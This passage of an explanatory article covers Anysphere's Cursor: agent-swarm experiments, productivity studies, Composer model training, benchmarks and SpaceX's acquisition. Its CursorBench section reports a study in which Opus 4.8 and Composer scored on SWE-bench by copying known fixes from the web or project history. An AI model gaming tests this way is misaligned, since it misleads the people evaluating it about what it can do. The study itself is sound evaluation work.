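Anysphere fixed the build and added instructions within days. Willison followed them and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages had obvious glitches but were readable and looked mostly right. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and this was roughly the quality he'd had in mind. He did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

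In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that Anysphere had tolerated small errors on purpose, because agents would spend much of their time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. He said that other agents usually fixed the errors a few commits later, so they did not pile up. That is a sensible way to run a swarm, but Anysphere could still have checked that the code compiled before it announced the result.

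A February post, summarised in Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, gave more detail on the harness. Anysphere had moved to separate roles because a single agent could not handle a task as large as a browser. One role, an integrator agent meant to resolve conflicts between the workers' changes, created more bottlenecks than it removed, according to The Decoder. Anysphere released part of the harness as a preview. It also offered long-running agents to customers on its Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans, with a harness that emphasised planning and following through.

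### SQLite from the manual

In July 2026 Lin admitted that the browser had fallen "far short of polished software". Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the old harness with a new one on a task that is easier to score. The agents had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access, source code or tests. Anysphere scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about this test.

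Lin tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four of the new runs eventually reached 100%. The differences in how the agents worked were larger still:

| Models | Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
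| Grok 4.5 | Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | Lines of code | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | Lines of code | 19,013 | 4,645 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. When this happened, workers had either overwritten the other agent's change or given up their own, so the new harness used a neutral agent to settle conflicts. The harness also blocked changes to oversized files until another agent split them up. Planners recorded design decisions in shared documents, which made two planners less likely to build the same thing in different ways. In the old Grok run, the agents had produced three separate SQL packages.

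Anysphere also replaced Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, because it couldn't keep up with hundreds of agents. The browser swarm had peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and the new system could reach 1,000 a second. But the SQLite results suggest that speed was not the main problem. With Grok 4.5, the old harness made 68,000 commits in two hours, while the new one made only about 1,000 but did much better. The browser's million lines are therefore weak evidence of how much useful work the agents did.

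Costs varied far more than quality. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Lin concluded that only a few decisions in a large project need the best models. But a more capable planner didn't necessarily save money. Anthropic's Fable 5 used fewer planning tokens than Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, and the run cost substantially more.

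SQLite is a favourable test case. Its source code is public and famous, so the models had very probably seen it in training, even though Anysphere kept it from them during the test. A company's own undocumented software would be harder. The queries also test whether the database gives correct answers, not whether it is fast or survives a power cut. Lin published the code from another run that used only Opus 4.8, and said the code looked great at first glance but Anysphere had not analysed it in depth.

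### Effects on programmers' work

The best-known independent test of tools like Cursor is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task, and when they could, they mostly used Cursor. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

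Only one participant had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and he was 38% faster with AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. That fits the idea that the tool takes practice, but it is only one person's result. That developer, Quentin Anthony, attributed the differences between developers less to ability than to whether they fell into bad habits, such as treating the model as a "magic bullet".

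METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the data unreliable because many developers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the true speed-up was larger.

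Other researchers have measured Cursor's effects on whole projects. A University of Chicago study, which Cursor publicised in November 2025, found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. Output rose sharply at first, but the gain faded within a couple of months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. Most of these projects had adopted Cursor before its agents could do much alone, so the results may not hold for newer versions. But they show why counting merged pull requests is not enough to measure Cursor's effects, since messy code can slow a project down later.

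Truell argued in 2024 that AI could not take over much more programming unless it could also check the results. Some programmers already rely on AI for this. Amplifying (2026) examined 120 merged pull requests by Cursor's agent from July and August 2026, each from a different GitHub repository. People had reviewed 71% of those in significant repositories, but only 40% of the whole sample. For the rest, the only checks came from automated tests, tools such as Bugbot, or whoever asked for the change.

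## Training its own models and becoming part of SpaceX

Anysphere presented itself as a research company from early on. Truell promised to spend some of the 2023 seed money on research, and a company statement in the October 2024 podcast interview described the staff as "a group of researchers and engineers" who built software and models. But the research served a product, and nearly everything on the two lists was a feature of the editor or something a feature needed.

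Anysphere's method was to build a tool, have its staff use it all day, record how people used it and train models on the records. This method produced Tab and the embedding model, but each did a narrow job. Cursor's agents still depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That began to change in October 2025, when Anysphere released the first Composer model.

### From Composer to Composer 2.5

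Anysphere promoted the first Composer as a fast model. Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding*, a market-research profile, repeats the company's claims that the model was four times as fast as similarly intelligent models and finished most turns in under 30 seconds. For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Anysphere scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold, but Composer's score on the company's internal test, CursorBench, rose only from 38.0% to 44.2%.

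Composer 2 reached 61.3% a month later. This time, besides adding RL, Anysphere continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby, Wettig et al., 2026) describes how Anysphere chose Kimi over two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. The team asked each model factual questions that had led earlier Composer models to search the web or read a library's source code. They also had each model reconstruct files after a long series of edits, and measured how well it predicted Anysphere's private codebase. Kimi scored highest on the questions, at 83.2%, but DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Anysphere picked Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems.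 The team ignored scores on agent tasks because RL would change them.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which only 32 billion are used for each token. Anysphere trained it further on a mix of mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then of 256,000, and finished with a short round of targeted coding examples. To test whether extra pretraining helps RL, the researchers made three versions of a much smaller model, each with a different amount of extra pretraining, and ran identical RL on all three. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after it. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect.

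In the RL stage, the agent attempted each problem several times, and training made the better attempts more likely. "Better" here means better than the rest of the group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ and the group's average is *r̄*, the attempt's advantage is *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. A popular method called GRPO also divides this by the group's standard deviation, σ:

(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ.

Anysphere left out the division by σ. If four attempts all solve a problem but one loses 0.02 for style, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. Dividing by σ gives the last attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed outright and received a reward of 0. Without the division, its advantage is −0.015 for the style penalty and −0.75 for the failure, so failing counts 50 times as much.

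The reward also fell with effort. If *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt used, the penalty is

C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort cost 2, while going from 99 units to 102 costs only about 0.3. Composer therefore learned to be quick with easy requests without giving up early on hard ones. It also picked up some bad habits, such as writing long trains of thought in code comments or using the terminal for everything. The researchers watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to discourage them.

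Cursor trained its models in copies of its own product. Each attempt at a task ran in its own virtual machine, on the same platform as Cursor's cloud agents. A duplicate of Cursor's servers provided tools such as semantic search. To train this way, a company that sold only models would have had to imitate another company's editor.

Anysphere also trained Composer on real user sessions, as it had done with Tab, and called this real-time RL. A user's request usually doesn't come with tests to check whether the answer is right, as a practice problem can, so the company has to infer success from what the user does next.

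Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, starting from the same Kimi model but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. A single reward at the end of a long job barely indicates which step went wrong, so Anysphere added written feedback on specific mistakes, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. The standard version cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

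### CursorBench and reward hacking

Anysphere built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure even though a later attempt succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with server logs full of irrelevant warnings and work out that a build tool has mistranslated one line. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that Chan and colleagues compared. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public test that uses bugs from open-source projects. Anysphere also measures cost, code quality and how the agent behaves towards the user.

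These were the scores in March 2026, in per cent. Anysphere ran the models in its own harness, except that it took Opus's score on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
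| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2.5 gained another 11 percentage points on CursorBench 3.1, a revised version of the test, according to Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026). Anysphere keeps making the test harder, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

Public tests have a different weakness. They use bugs that have already been fixed, so an agent with internet access can find and copy the fix. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Jain measured it in June 2026 in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A second agent audited 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it had found the fix in the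 project's saved history. Of its successful solutions, 63% were copies of a known fix.

Jain then deleted the history and blocked all internet access except to a list of sites that host software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Some of the losses may not come from losing access to the answers, because the block also stops an agent from reading documentation. Opus 4.8 lost only about 16% of its score, so it could evidently have solved many of the problems without looking up the answers.

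The finding casts doubt on some of Composer's progress between versions. Composer 2.5 scored about six points higher than Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but its score on that benchmark fell by 7.5 points under Jain's restrictions. Without a restricted score for Composer 2, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better programming and how much from better searching.

Jain recommended tests based on private code, such as CursorBench. This suits Anysphere, because outsiders can't run CursorBench, though the company has earned some trust by publishing the worst result in the study for its own model. But private code can leak into training too. Chan and colleagues had written in March that CursorBench avoided this problem completely, yet in July Cursor left the benchmark out of the results for a new model, Grok 4.5, because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally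 gone into the training data.

### How much was Anysphere's own work?

After reports that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. But by starting from another lab's trillion-weight model, Anysphere had skipped the most expensive part of making one, and critics could fairly ask what it had added.

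Anysphere attributed the value it had added to Kimi to its data and its RL. Composer 2's 25-point lead over Kimi on CursorBench seems to support this, but Composer had trained in Cursor's harness and Kimi had not. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests, which is close to Composer 2's score. Some of the added value was therefore familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful to Cursor's customers but isn't the same as being better at programming. Terminal-Bench is stronger evidence of a general improvement, because Composer 2 beat even Moonshot's own figure for Kimi by 11 points.

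Chan and colleagues found that Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during RL training, which suggests that it learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Some researchers argue that RL teaches a model little and mainly makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already find in several tries. If that were the case here, the best score should have stayed about the same.

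They also thought Composer 2 was probably smaller than rival models of similar ability, and that further scaling would improve it. Anysphere needed far more computing power for that.

### SpaceX and the Grok models

Anysphere also had a commercial reason to want bigger models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied Cursor's models while selling competing products, which squeezed Anysphere's profit margins, as the investor Tunguz pointed out. Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of chips, but by April 2026 its models' weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, had fallen 90% from its peak. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, and later renamed it SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI.

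In April SpaceX signed a $10 billion partnership with Anysphere that included an option to buy the company. It exercised the option on 16 June, a week after its stock-market debut, and completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August, according to the technology site tbreak. Cursor said the main benefit was computing power, because it would have "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" for building stronger models that cost less to run.

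In March, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, needed to be rebuilt from the foundations. In May he announced that a new base model had finished training with "a lot of Cursor data", as Gizmodo reported. Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies trained together, came out on 8 July. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how people and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Many of those agents must have run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and the announcement does not explain how the companies handled those models' output.

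Unlike Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 also trained on science, research papers and office work. The loop of using a product and training on the results now included agents that made training material. Engineers specified practice problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested the environments. Cursor estimated that some of the environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

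Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, after a longer run of supplementary training. The team used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the worked examples that the new model learned from, then filtered out the faulty ones. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points above Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, and SpaceX advertised it as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had started RL, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

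Safety had little place in Anysphere's published plans. The 2023 list has no item on safety or misuse, and Plushcap's summary of the 2024 list mentions none. The founders knew of some risks, since Sanger had talked about hidden instructions in code comments. The Composer 2 report describes limits on agents' internet access during training, and tests of whether Composer follows instructions and leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. It has no tests for misuse. Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.5 had one sentence on safety, which mentioned new safeguards that reflected the model's cybersecurity capabilities but did not describe the safeguards. LatchBio, an outside evaluator, found that Grok 4.6 detected and refused dangerous biological queries more reliably than any other leading system, according to a summary by SpaceXSI (2026).

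### OpenAI's cut-off and the new name

OpenAI had led Anysphere's seed round and supplied it with models for nearly four years. Two weeks after the sale to SpaceX, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying them on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra, before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

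OpenAI also had a competing coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Within hours of the decision, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would instead add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext. Anthropic was also a SpaceX customer, having signed an agreement in May to use one of its data centres.

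The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product and added Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output. OpenAI was probably worried that SpaceX would train Grok on it. Cursor still depended on outside suppliers despite owning a model lab. It wanted OpenAI's models, and had spent three months at risk of losing them because SpaceX owned it.

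On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, the name of the terminal-based coding agent it had launched in May. Cursor's harness now runs both products, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The terminal tool also gained models from Anthropic and Google, along with several open models.

SpaceX has published less research since the purchase than Anysphere did before it. The announcement of Grok 4.6 outlines how the team trained the model, but most of the posts SpaceXSI has listed since August are product news. None seems comparable to the Composer 2 report, which included formulas and notes on what had not worked.

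Truell, one of the four founders, was a SpaceX executive by late August 2026. The Composer 2 report, from March, lists him and two other founders, Sanger and Asif, as contributors. The fourth, Lunnemark, is not listed, but the list covers only the Composer research team.
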